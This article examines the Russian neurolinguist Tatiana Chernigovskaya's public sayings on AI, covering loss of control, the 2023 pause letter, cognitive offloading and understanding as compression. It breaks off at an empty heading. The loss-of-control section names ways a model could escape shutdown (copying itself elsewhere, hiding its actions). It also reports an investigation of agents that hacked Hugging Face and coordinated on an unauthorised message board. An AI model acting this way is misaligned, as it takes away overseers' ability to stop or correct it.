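# Tatiana Chernigovskaya's sayings about artificial intelligence and their influence in Russia

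## Chernigovskaya's career, lectures and audience

Tatiana Chernigovskaya, born in Leningrad in 1947, is a Russian neurolinguist who studies how the brain handles language. She directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University, and for more than fifteen years she has also explained the brain to the general public on television, on stage and online. Much of her recent public speaking has been about artificial intelligence (AI). She discusses whether people can keep control of it, how it affects memory and thought, and whether a machine understands anything. News outlets quote short remarks from these talks without the surrounding context. How far to trust such remarks depends partly on her expertise, and she has worked mostly on speech.

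### Training and posts

She graduated in English philology at Leningrad's university, specialising in experimental phonetics, the laboratory study of speech sounds. She then moved into physiology and worked until 1998 at the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry, in laboratories that studied bioacoustics, the differences between the brain's two hemispheres, and the senses of different species. Her official biography, St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya*, gives the titles of her two theses. The first, in 1977, earned her a candidate's degree (roughly a PhD) in physiology. It examined how people hear slow rises and falls in loudness, which carry much of the rhythm of syllables in speech. The second, in 1993, was on the evolution of language and cognition and earned her the higher Russian doctorate, in both linguistics and physiology.

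She started the university's master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies, which the biography describes as the first in Russia. In 2020 she had her laboratory turned into the present institute. The university credits her with more than 360 scholarly works.

The same biography lists thirteen dissertations that Chernigovskaya supervised between 1996 and 2018, which give a fair picture of her field. Their topics include hearing words in noise, how adults talk to small children, a Russian-Norwegian pidgin, sentences with two possible readings, and the first moments of recognising a printed word. Neither these dissertations nor the career described above involved designing or training AI systems. She does have a formal role in Russian discussion of AI, having joined the bureau of the Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of AI and cognitive research in 2019. Writing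 as a theorist in *Once More on the Brain and Semiosis*, Chernigovskaya (2021) complained that current work on signs and the brain underrates what is specifically human in thought and language, and discussed attempts to model these in artificial systems. Her background equips her well to discuss what understanding a sentence involves, but gives her no special knowledge of whether engineers can switch a system off.

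She is modest about her research. When her university asked about recent discoveries in a March 2025 interview, *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025), she answered that nothing she had done in science "qualifies as a discovery". She said that discoveries are rare and few scientists make them. She was applying a high standard, and in the same answer she described studies of reading, decision-making, and how simultaneous interpreters cope with the speed of their work.

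In the same interview, Chernigovskaya told a story about large language models, the kind of AI she now mentions most. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese DeepSeek, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write and respond to text. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each error. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Chernigovskaya said the rector of a large Moscow university had asked DeepSeek who she was. Within minutes he had a detailed account of her teachers, her early work and how her interests had shifted. When she saw it, she took it for a paper somebody had written about her. She concluded that these networks can analyse information as well as collect it.

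Language models can do this, but her own career is an easy test. The university has published an account of it in nearly the same words at least twice, in the biography and in an older CV, *Chernigovskaya Tatiana Vladimirovna*. Both run from training through early research to later posts, so a model with access to either would have found much of the story already in order. She said that she would struggle to write such a detailed paper about a colleague, because it takes long work with sources to learn which ideas a person abandoned and which they embraced. An accurate account of those changes would be better evidence, but she did not say that DeepSeek had produced one, or whether she had found mistakes in its text.

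### From television to a mass audience

The Academy of Sciences gave Chernigovskaya a diploma for popularising science in 2008. Her series *The Starry Sky of Thinking* appeared in 2010 on Kultura, the state television channel for the arts and learning, followed by *Meeting at the Summit* in 2014. She also presented a series of interviews, *Night. Intellect*, on Channel Five, a national channel based in St Petersburg. In *Brainstorm*, the philosopher Asya Filatova (2017) lists all three among the decade's most striking projects in Russian popular brain science, along with Chernigovskaya's many videos on the educational site PostNauka and a huge number of lectures and interviews on YouTube and in popular magazines.

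Chernigovskaya also wrote for print while she was appearing on screen. In *Ariadne's Thread and Madeleines*, an article for *V Mire Nauki*, the Russian edition of *Scientific American*, Chernigovskaya (2012) wrote about consciousness, which everyone knows by intuition but nobody can define. Her book *The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat* appeared in 2013, and *The Brain and Its Self*, written with the neurobiologist Konstantin Anokhin, followed in 2026. Svetlana Yastrebova reviewed the later book in *What is my mind?* (2026) for Troitsky Variant — Nauka, a newspaper published by scientists and science journalists. According to her review, it opens with a short history of brain research, followed by long conversations that Chernigovskaya and Anokhin recorded in the Altai mountains. The last part collects articles and records of their appearances on television and at conferences, so much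 of the book began as speech.

After this public work, Chernigovskaya received the "For Loyalty to Science" prize in 2016 and the Academy's gold medal for promoting scientific knowledge for 2017. Her best-known award internationally is the Oganesson Prize, which the physicist Yuri Oganessian and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) set up in 2023. She received the 2024 prize at a ceremony in Moscow in February 2025, according to St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya is a laureate of the OGANESSON Prize* (2025). Her citation covered research across neurobiology, linguistics and psychology as well as popularisation. JINR announced the 2025 winners, who did not include her, that September in *Winners of 2025 OGANESSON Prize announced* (2025).

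All this suggests that her audience is large, but nobody seems to have measured it. In its accounts of her, the university lists programmes and honours but gives no viewing figures. Filatova's "huge number" of videos is an impression rather than a count. Dated totals for online views, tickets sold to her talks, copies of her books and press mentions are missing, so any statement of how many Russians have heard her is a guess.

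Even if someone added up her view counts, the total would be an imprecise measure of her audience. The science news outlet T-invariant has reported that YouTube is gradually ceasing to work properly in Russia. If her Russian viewers move to another platform, her YouTube figures will fall even though her audience stays the same. Older totals can overstate her audience, because one listener who watches forty lectures adds forty views.

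Such figures would in any case measure only her reach, meaning how many people see or hear her words. Influence is a change in what people believe or do that would not have happened without those words. If a million people watch her warn against handing one's thinking to a chatbot, and some of them then write their own essays when they would otherwise have used ChatGPT, she has influenced those people. To detect this, a researcher would need to compare viewers with similar people who had not watched, or at least know what the viewers did before. A prize jury's decision shows what other scientists and communicators think of her, but it provides neither kind of evidence.

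### How a talk is built

A lecture Chernigovskaya gave at ITMO University, a technical university in St Petersburg, shows how her memorable lines come about. She probably gave it in early 2018, since she refers to a Club of Rome report from the previous December. ITMO News' *Challenges of the Digital Age* is an edited English version, so its order of ideas is more reliable than its exact wording.

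She begins with a session she has just attended at the Nikitsky Club, a Moscow discussion club, which debated the Club of Rome's report on the state of the world. She takes from the report the idea that humanity's effect on the planet has become overwhelming and that nobody can escape the digital age. The world is no longer "human-dimensional", she says, because people hand more and more of their functions to machines that decide faster than any living thing can notice. She also predicts a "civilization of idleness", because she expects automation to push a great many people out of work within five years, or perhaps fewer. She says there is bad news for anyone who expects these people to spend their time "playing lutes, writing sonnets and painting pictures".

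That last line, about lutes and sonnets, is the one listeners remember, and it is also the least supported step in the argument. The forecast about jobs can be checked because its deadline passed around 2023, though she never put a number on "a great many". Her examples, factories run by a few dozen specialists and routine legal work done by computer, show that automation was under way but not how fast it was moving. The published text gives no evidence for the claim about idle people. The claim relies on the audience's sense of what people are like, and the joke works just as well if the forecast fails. People who repeat only the joke leave out the forecast, which is the part that could turn out wrong.

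Later in the lecture Chernigovskaya again draws a general claim from an anecdote, this time with better support. In her first year as a student, she recalls, a lecturer who had written a small book simply read it aloud in class. She used to wonder why she was crossing the city to hear what she could have read at home in half an hour. She concludes that universities no longer need teachers who merely pass on information. "OK Google" will answer almost anything, she adds, but not always truthfully, so students need a person who can show them which sources to trust. The anecdote shows that reading a text aloud adds nothing for someone who can read. It gives less support to her further claim that studying under a living teacher is far more effective than taking an online course. Testing that claim would require a comparison of students. She allowed that online courses are useful as a supplement,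 and one made under her leadership, on neurolinguistics, won an international award in 2023.

Her manner had changed little by August 2026, when she addressed a cognitive science conference in Nizhny Novgorod. According to the regional agency NIA Nizhny Novgorod's report, *We Ought to Come to Our Senses* (2026), she opened by asking how many people have ever lived, then called the question stupid because the answer depends on whom one counts as human. To argue that cognition is not unique to humans, she described ants and told a story about the Dalai Lama. She had asked him whether a mosquito has consciousness. "Of course," he said, and when a mosquito then landed on his hand, he eased it onto a sheet of paper and released it outside. The story is not evidence that mosquitoes are conscious, but it makes the question memorable.

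The agency put that report online at 10:55 a.m. At 11:16 it published a second item, *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2026), with her name and one sentence from the lecture as the headline: "I know several people with perfect memory who are very unintelligent." In the lecture, the sentence was part of an argument about AI and the difference between storing information and understanding it. The item explains this, but the headline does not mention AI, so anyone who reads only the headline sees a quip about people she knows.

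Chernigovskaya also quotes other people constantly, which matters for anyone tracing her words. In the ITMO lecture she borrows from Aldous Huxley and adapts the old saying about stepping twice into the same river. In Nizhny Novgorod she cited the psychologist Lev Vygotsky on thought taking shape in words. In the 2025 interview she applied to AI the line "Shadow, know your place", which comes from a play by Evgeny Schwartz. A clip or caption can easily omit the original author and make the line look like hers. Her own attributions can also be wrong. *It's Not Me, It's My Brain* (Chernigovskaya, 2013) has an epigraph attributed to Edward Lear, the limerick about a young lady named Bright who travelled faster than light "in a relative way". The botanist Reginald Buller wrote it, and Lear died in 1888, seventeen years before Einstein published the theory of relativity.

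### Criticism, and the authority of the brain

It is hard to find a named critic who has made a sustained case against her popular work, so there is no reply from her to report. The reviews are friendly or mild. Yastrebova found the 2026 book demanding in places but well worth trying, and she liked that its historical part leaves out the stock stories of brain science. In *Review of T. V. Chernigovskaya's Book*, written for a psychology journal, Aleksandrov and Sergienko (2015) remarked that the title of the 2013 book intrigues and stirs mixed feelings.

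The existing objections are general. *Presenting Scientific Knowledge in the Dialogue of Media* (Beloedova, Vyrovtseva and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier researcher's complaint that non-specialists have moved into popular science and lowered its quality. The complaint only partly applies to Chernigovskaya when she lectures on the brain and AI, because she is a specialist on the brain and a well-read outsider on AI.

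Filatova criticises what she and others call "brain culture", the habit of explaining love, politics, art or religion by pointing to the brain. Nobody disputes, she observes, that something is going on in the brains of ballerinas and Buddhist monks, but this tells us little about beauty or religious experience. She names Chernigovskaya first in a list of seven researchers who have contributed enormously to popular neuroscience, and criticises none of them. She even suggests that Russian scientists tend to promise less in public than their Western colleagues. *In Search of the Spirit of Neurocentrism*, by the sociologist Grigory Yudin (2020), describes the same spread from the laboratory into everyday life and calls brain science an important cultural phenomenon of the early twenty-first century.

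Filatova bases her account of the effect on audiences on an experiment that the American psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. They gave lay people, students and experts explanations of psychological findings, some in ordinary psychological terms and some with neuroscience added. People found the versions with neuroscience more convincing, especially if they knew little about the brain. Neuroscientists were the least swayed. Filatova reports that brain scans made the explanations even more persuasive, but that this effect shrank in later experiments, perhaps because people had grown used to the pictures.

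The experiment used written sentences and involved neither a famous speaker nor AI, so applying its result directly to a lecture hall in St Petersburg would be a stretch. Still, it identifies a real risk in her case. When she says that recalling a memory rewrites it, her training is a reason to listen. When she forecasts the labour market or says that people will be unable to shut AI down, the word "neuroscientist" in the caption makes her argument more persuasive than its reasons justify. A fair test is whether one would accept the same argument from an economist or an engineer.

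Chernigovskaya has some sympathy with this line of thought. Her 2013 essay, subtitled "Dangerous times for the human in human beings", takes its title from an excuse she distrusts, that of blaming the brain for one's bad conduct or even one's whole life. She predicted that this fashion would cross the ocean to Russia, though it had not yet done so.

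## Her warning that people may lose control of AI

In an interview with her university in March 2025, Chernigovskaya said, "We will not be able to shut AI down." She also said that as people use AI more, they have to settle "who is the master in the house". Both remarks concern loss of control, when people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The published English is probably a translation.

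### The two sayings in context

The interviewer had asked how risky it is for people to get used to AI's help. In the text that St Petersburg University published, she first praises AI's speed, memory and tirelessness, then says she fears that people will stop thinking for themselves, and then turns to control. She says AI could become very dangerous because it already does better than humans at many tasks and will keep improving, and that only naive people are not worried. Some of her colleagues call the worry alarmist because people made AI and can switch it off. She says they "are just not fully informed about the situation." She then makes the remark about shutting AI down and concludes that humanity is in danger.

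She didn't name these colleagues or say what they had failed to learn, but people who hold the view are easy to find. In September 2026, the cybersecurity expert Alexander Dvoryansky said that AI is completely under human control and rests on the principle "do no harm to humans", according to Lenta.ru's *AI Declared Fully under Human Control in Russia* (2026). Developers do train models to avoid harm, but this only makes good behaviour more likely and cannot guarantee complete control. Chernigovskaya is right to reject the argument that people can stop a thing simply because they built it.

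The phrase about the master in the house comes a paragraph later. She says scientists and doctors already use AI and will keep using it, so people must stay in charge and not let it "do whatever it wants". The original Russian phrase is probably the everyday idiom *kto v dome khozyain*, roughly "who's boss at home". It also recalls Freud's remark that the ego is not master in its own house, though she does not mention him. Later in the interview, next to the line "Shadow, know your place", she says people should direct AI and cooperate with it, but not follow it.

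This is a demand, so no event can prove it false. It also covers AI that people are still able to turn off. Suppose the staff of a bank approve every loan that a program recommends and refuse all the others. They could turn the program off at any time, but in practice its recommendations determine who gets a loan.

The shutdown saying, by contrast, is a forecast with no date or condition. The March 2025 interview gives only part of her reasoning, which starts from AI's growing abilities. Few people would dispute that those abilities are growing, and she does not claim that machines have caught up with people in everything. In St Petersburg University's *The gap between AI and natural intelligence remains unbridged*, she says that the gap in meaning between machines and people has not yet closed, and that "yet" is the key word. But being better at a task does not make a program hard to stop.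 Chess programs have beaten every human for years, and people can still close them easily. The rest of her argument is in an interview from six months earlier.

### The wrong name, and AlphaGo's move

In 2024, Olga Lipich of RIA Novosti, a state news agency, interviewed Chernigovskaya at length, mostly about consciousness in people and animals. St Petersburg University's English version is titled *Man may stop being the "king of nature"* (2024). Lipich asked whether the Russian term for artificial intelligence is a correct translation. Chernigovskaya replied that the name is wrong and that specialists have complained about it for twenty years, but nobody has managed to change it. A common complaint is that the Russian *intellekt* suggests intellect, something loftier than the English "intelligence", but Chernigovskaya gave a different reason. She said that artificial intelligence is just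 a program that solves problems, and that if people were discussing only that, they would not ask whether it is conscious or worry about it.

She has a point that people use the term "artificial intelligence" loosely. Vitaly Sergeev, deputy chair of the St Petersburg branch of the Academy of Sciences, made a similar one in the branch's *Scientist Warns of a Fatal Mistake in Developing AI* (2026). He said that some people use the term for advanced automation of production and others for machine learning or work with big data, and that this vagueness creates huge expectations and serious risks. But a program that only solves problems may still be a reason to worry. A computer worm is not conscious, yet its author may be unable to stop it once it has spread.

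Chernigovskaya is worried because programs now teach themselves. She told Lipich that their creators sometimes do not understand what the programs are doing, or whether they still follow the Aristotelian logic "that we have built in". Her example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one in March 2016. She says that the program made a move no one had ever made before, and that experts found it incredibly beautiful, could not understand where it came from, and called its logic "alien".

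The famous move was the 37th of the second game, and it astonished commentators because strong players had learned to avoid that kind of move so early on. How AlphaGo chose it is less mysterious than her account suggests. The program first learned to predict moves from records of games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it looked ahead through possible continuations and estimated its chance of winning from each. DeepMind's engineers found that the program had put the odds of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. But it played the move because its search rated it highly.

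So the makers could explain the procedure, but they could not give the kind of reason a Go teacher would give, because the program judged positions using a mass of numbers adjusted in training. Nobody had built Aristotelian logic into that part, so the program could not have abandoned it. Chernigovskaya is still right, more broadly, that a program can learn to do something better than its makers and surprise them while doing it.

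Being surprised by an AI is far from losing control of it. AlphaGo could only choose moves, and the DeepMind employee who sat opposite Lee and placed its stones could have left the game.

Alexander Kugaevskikh, an associate professor of software engineering at ITMO University, has drawn the same distinction. In Lenta.ru's *Risks of Losing Control over AI Assessed in Russia* (2026), he said that even if the logic of neural networks became too complex for people to follow, this would not mean losing control of the networks' behaviour. He added that the leading developers' fears have no serious basis. He works in the field, so his disagreement with her is not obviously due to ignorance.

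His distinction is sound, but it does not justify dismissing the fears. When people cannot follow a program's reasoning, they have to judge it by its results. That is good enough in Go, where a bad result is a lost game. It is much riskier when a program can send messages or run code on other people's computers, because it may do harm before anyone has judged the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to delay the creation of AI far more capable than people, agrees with Chernigovskaya here. It holds that nobody understands how current systems work internally well enough to control them completely.

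### What happened with the pause letter

Chernigovskaya also argues that nobody can stop AI development. When Lipich asked whether rival powers would use AI and biotechnology to gain advantages, including military ones, she had no doubt that they would. As an example, she said that Elon Musk wrote a letter proposing a break from AI development, and that many people signed it, but a very significant part of the specialists refused because they wanted a total ban. In her example, a rival company then answers that the others may ban AI for themselves if they like, but it will not give it up.

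The letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and her account of it is wrong in several respects. Musk signed it but did not write it. The institute, an American non-profit known as FLI, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. The mistake is understandable because Musk was one of the most famous signatories and, as Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted, his foundation was a major donor to FLI.

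The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that independent auditors could check.

One well-known refusal to sign fits her description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME, that he refused because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere, with no end date. Even so, he considered a six-month pause better than nothing and respected those who signed. One of them was Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time.

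Other prominent people who did not sign the letter gave quite different reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said China would not stop even if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety, as Daniel (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected that a six-month moratorium would not help unless the whole world joined.

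Another group thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. They had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, which the letter cited. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, argued that AI was already doing harm through the people and companies that deploy it. It called on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. One of the group, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

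Nobody seems to have surveyed the specialists who did not sign, so the share who wanted a total ban is unknown. Among the published reasons for not signing, only Yudkowsky's was that he wanted one. Hinton's reason is closer to Chernigovskaya's own opinion that a rival will always carry on, so it is odd that she said those who refused wanted a ban. Better evidence for her general warning came two months later. Altman, Hassabis and Hinton had rejected the pause, but not because they thought AI was safe, and all three signed a one-sentence statement, which Fortune also covered, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

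### Would a rival always carry on?

She was right about the outcome in 2023. The companies did not pause, and six months later FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to pause but felt trapped by competition.

The letter anticipated this objection. It asked for a pause that was public, verifiable and included "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. FLI added that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. It pointed to biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming them. Those biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do, so the precedent is encouraging but not very close.

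Chernigovskaya says somebody will always continue, but even where that is true, a ban can survive one defector if others can detect and punish the breach. The letter lists changes to human embryos that children would inherit among the technologies that society has held back. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied that restraint and announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A court in China sent him to prison, and other laboratories did not rush to copy him. For AI, the practical question is whether governments could detect and punish breaches, which she did not discuss.

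Even if she is right that the rival would carry on, so that one company's decision to stop will not rid the world of AI, whether that company can switch off its own model is a separate question. Her story assumes that it can, because a company that bans AI for itself has stopped its own work.

A large language model runs on computers in data centres, and whoever operates those computers can normally end the program or cut the power. People would lose this control only if something else went wrong. For example, the model might copy itself to machines elsewhere, or hide what it is doing until it is too late to stop it. A hospital or power company might also depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off. Chernigovskaya describes none of these possibilities in either interview.

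She could have made a better argument by citing DeepSeek, which had so impressed her. Its developers let anyone download the model, so many people hold copies that neither the company nor any government can recall. Nobody can switch off all of these copies, though each owner can switch off their own.

The saying makes most sense as a claim about the technology as a whole. Right after it, she says that AI will stay in use in medicine, space research and other fields, and that people must therefore control it. Her call for control would make little sense if she meant that no individual system could be stopped. But she was answering colleagues who say "we can shut it down", and someone who reads the sentence alone will probably imagine a machine that prevents people from turning it off, a claim for which she offered no evidence.

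Some evidence has appeared since her warning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by outside researchers, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. The agents coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI lacked effective control of them then, though an operator can lose control in this way and still be able to shut the agents down.

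Microsoft also treats the danger as possible. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes loss of control among the risks for which the company assesses its most advanced models, and the definition covers a model that people can no longer reliably shut down. The company's draft code of conduct of September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown. The rule does not show that models will obey it, but it suggests that Microsoft does not take their compliance for granted. This makes the colleagues she criticised look too confident, but it does not establish that people "will not be able" to shut AI down.

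### What she wants done

In the March 2025 interview, Chernigovskaya says that the question is how to limit AI's functions and keep control of it. She does not ask for a ban, but she speaks with approval of people who want global systems to prevent a loss of control. She also says that only the most talented of the top students are good enough to work on the problem, and that society must find and support them.

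She gives no detail on any of this, and her plea for global control is hard to reconcile with her remarks of 2024. If a rival company will always ignore a ban, it may ignore a limit too. FLI at least suggested something inspectors could measure, the total computation used to train a model, and only a few developers can afford the largest training runs. Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, shares her worry. In RT's *Analyst Kuznetsov: The Threats of AI Development Are Real* (2026), he says that effective international control will be extremely hard to set up. Talented researchers might find better ways to keep a model within limits, but they cannot make a competing country adopt them.

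She would limit AI to certain functions, such as handling large datasets, doing routine work and helping with research. Her favourite example is medical imaging. No doctor can examine and describe thousands of X-rays and tomography scans and pick out the signs of disease, she says, so help from AI "should be welcomed". She thinks creative work and the search for new ideas should stay with people.

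That division protects human skills better than human control. A program that marks a shadow on an X-ray is fairly safe because a doctor can reject its finding. If the same program could order treatment, the risk would rise even though its work would be no more creative. A limit meant to prevent loss of control would have to cover what a system may do without human approval, which her examples don't specify.

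## Her sayings on thinking, memory and understanding

Chernigovskaya wants to keep creative work for people partly because she fears what will happen to them if they stop doing it. In the March 2025 interview, St Petersburg University asked her about neural networks that come up with the ideas and leave people to add the finishing touches. She called this a dead end and blamed laziness. If people hand all their mental work to machines, she asked, "what will be left for us to do? Simply eat hamburgers?"

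### Hamburgers and lost abilities

She had made much the same joke in 2018, about idle people who would not be writing sonnets. In 2024 she told RIA Novosti that a world with a real Albrecht Dürer does not need another, and wondered what people would do with the rest of their time on the planet. This is not very convincing as a worry about leisure, because people still play chess although programs play it better, and anyone who enjoys writing sonnets can go on writing them. Paid work is different, because an employer can choose the machine. She called companies that use AI to get faster results short-sighted and asked what would happen to them in five years, but did not answer.

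Her more testable claim is about cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. She admitted that there was little large-scale research, but said she had recently read several journal articles, which she didn't name, suggesting that people who entrust complex tasks to AI can lose some of their own creative ability. One may be a survey of 666 people that Michael Gerlich published in January 2025, in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. But critical thinking is not the same as creativity, and a single survey cannot show whether AI weakened people's thinking or weaker thinkers relied on AI more.

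The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), appeared three months after her interview. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another a search engine and the third no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting what they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

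The evidence for lasting damage is thin. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They pointed out that weaker connectivity may only reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and that people in the fourth session were writing on topics they had already seen. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools, so outside help did not in itself harm recall. Kosmyna's team call the study preliminary on their project's web page and leave long-term effects on memory and creativity to future research.

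*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 1,222 participants in all. In one, some people solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, and others solved them without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The people who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped almost twice as many.

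That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass this filter by copying its answers. So they repeated the experiment with 667 new people, all screened beforehand with an unaided test. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

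The session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Some may simply have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. The result is good evidence that copying answers leaves people less ready for the next problem, but it doesn't show how their abilities would be affected a month later.

Longer studies have had mixed results. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but when it was taken away, students who had used it scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the harm. In another experiment in the review, undergraduates who had used ordinary generative AI did better on unaided tests, and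 still did so a week later. Liu and colleagues mention one study, by Barcaui, that found lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. Riva and colleagues consider the evidence on lasting effects limited, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise warns that the main experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

Chernigovskaya distinguishes routine work from creative work, and she welcomes AI in medical imaging, where it takes over a tiring and repetitive task. One finding complicates this distinction because it suggests that doctors may lose skill at the routine tasks they hand over. After endoscopists at several centres began routinely using AI to spot growths in the bowel, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

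None of these experiments measured whether people became less creative after using AI. Riva and colleagues cite one in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more alike. That is a reason to worry about sameness, but the writers had AI's help, so the result does not show what they could have written without it. Chernigovskaya's warning would fit the evidence better if it were about losing practice rather than "creative abilities", because people who let AI do a task they are still learning often learn less.

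### Perfect memory and understanding

In her August 2026 lecture in Nizhny Novgorod, Chernigovskaya raised a similar worry about memory. According to NIA Nizhny Novgorod, she retold an observation by Alexander Auzan, dean of economics at Moscow State University, that his strong students can prepare a 72-slide presentation but no longer remember the eighth and tenth slides when someone asks about a contradiction between them. She said memory now lies "in the pocket", and asked why anyone would remember the multiplication table when a device does the calculating.

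Calculators are a good test of that question because schools have used them for decades. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But a calculator does only the arithmetic, and the student still has to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can do both, so the finding may not apply to chatbots. Auzan's students made 72 slides, and that number may also explain why they forgot them.

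She made her remark about people with perfect memory who are "very unintelligent" later in the lecture, adding that they know everything but are very bad at working things out. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, but the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described a better case in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), that of Solomon Shereshevsky, who could memorise long tables of numbers and recall them years later. He once learned a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on without noticing the pattern.

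Chernigovskaya used the remark to separate thinking from understanding. "Understanding is compression," she said, and gave the example of working out what a text is about in the end. NIA Nizhny Novgorod reports that she cited the philosopher David Chalmers in this context. The report does not make clear whether she credited him with the sentence or only with the distinction, but a reader will easily take the sentence for his.

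The idea is much older than the debate about chatbots. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002) argued that "comprehension is compression". His 2005 lecture *Epistemology as Information Theory* contains her sentence almost word for word, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!", and traces the central idea to Leibniz in 1686. If she did credit Chalmers with it, she was probably mistaken. He may have repeated it somewhere, but it does not appear in the slides of two talks he gave in 2023 on whether language models think and understand.

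Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a computer program that prints out the facts, and measuring its length in bits. A program can always do this by containing the whole list of facts, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it produces. The first million even numbers fill a thick book, but a one-line program can print them all. For a million random coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list. Shereshevsky memorized his table of numbers as a long list, though a short rule would have produced it.

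Chernigovskaya's version is looser. Chaitin's program has to reproduce every fact, whereas someone who says what a novel is about leaves out nearly everything and has to judge what matters. That is closer to what people usually mean by understanding a text, but it is a poor argument against AI, since language models routinely summarise texts, often well.

Language models also compress in the stricter sense, because a program that predicts text can be used to store it in less space. A fragment to which the program gives probability *p* needs only about −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half takes one bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict better therefore trains it to compress better. Chaitin would count the size of the model as well, which reduces the saving, but compression still does not distinguish people from machines.

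Chernigovskaya's other reason is that AI, which learns from human texts, has no real picture of the world but is trained well enough to behave as if it had one. As evidence, she said that it has trouble applying knowledge from one field to another and relating knowledge to the physical world.

Chalmers disagrees with part of this. His 2023 lecture *Can Large Language Models Think?* describes a model that has read a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway. Working out which stations lie on which lines helps the model predict the next answer, so a sophisticated model will tend to do it. It then has a picture of the subway's structure, though it has never seen, heard or smelled the subway. Kenneth Li and colleagues found something similar in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could read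 from its internal numbers which squares were occupied. When they altered those numbers, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model therefore did more than behave as if it had a picture of the board, although an Othello board is very simple.

Chalmers is closer to her on understanding. In a New York debate that March, he distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and suggested that current models may do the first without the second. He thought that beyond this distinction, whether they "really" understand becomes partly a dispute about words. Chernigovskaya's claim that AI only acts as if it understood is plausible if she means that it has no such experience, but much weaker if she means that nothing inside the program corresponds to the world.

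### Information, knowledge and teachers

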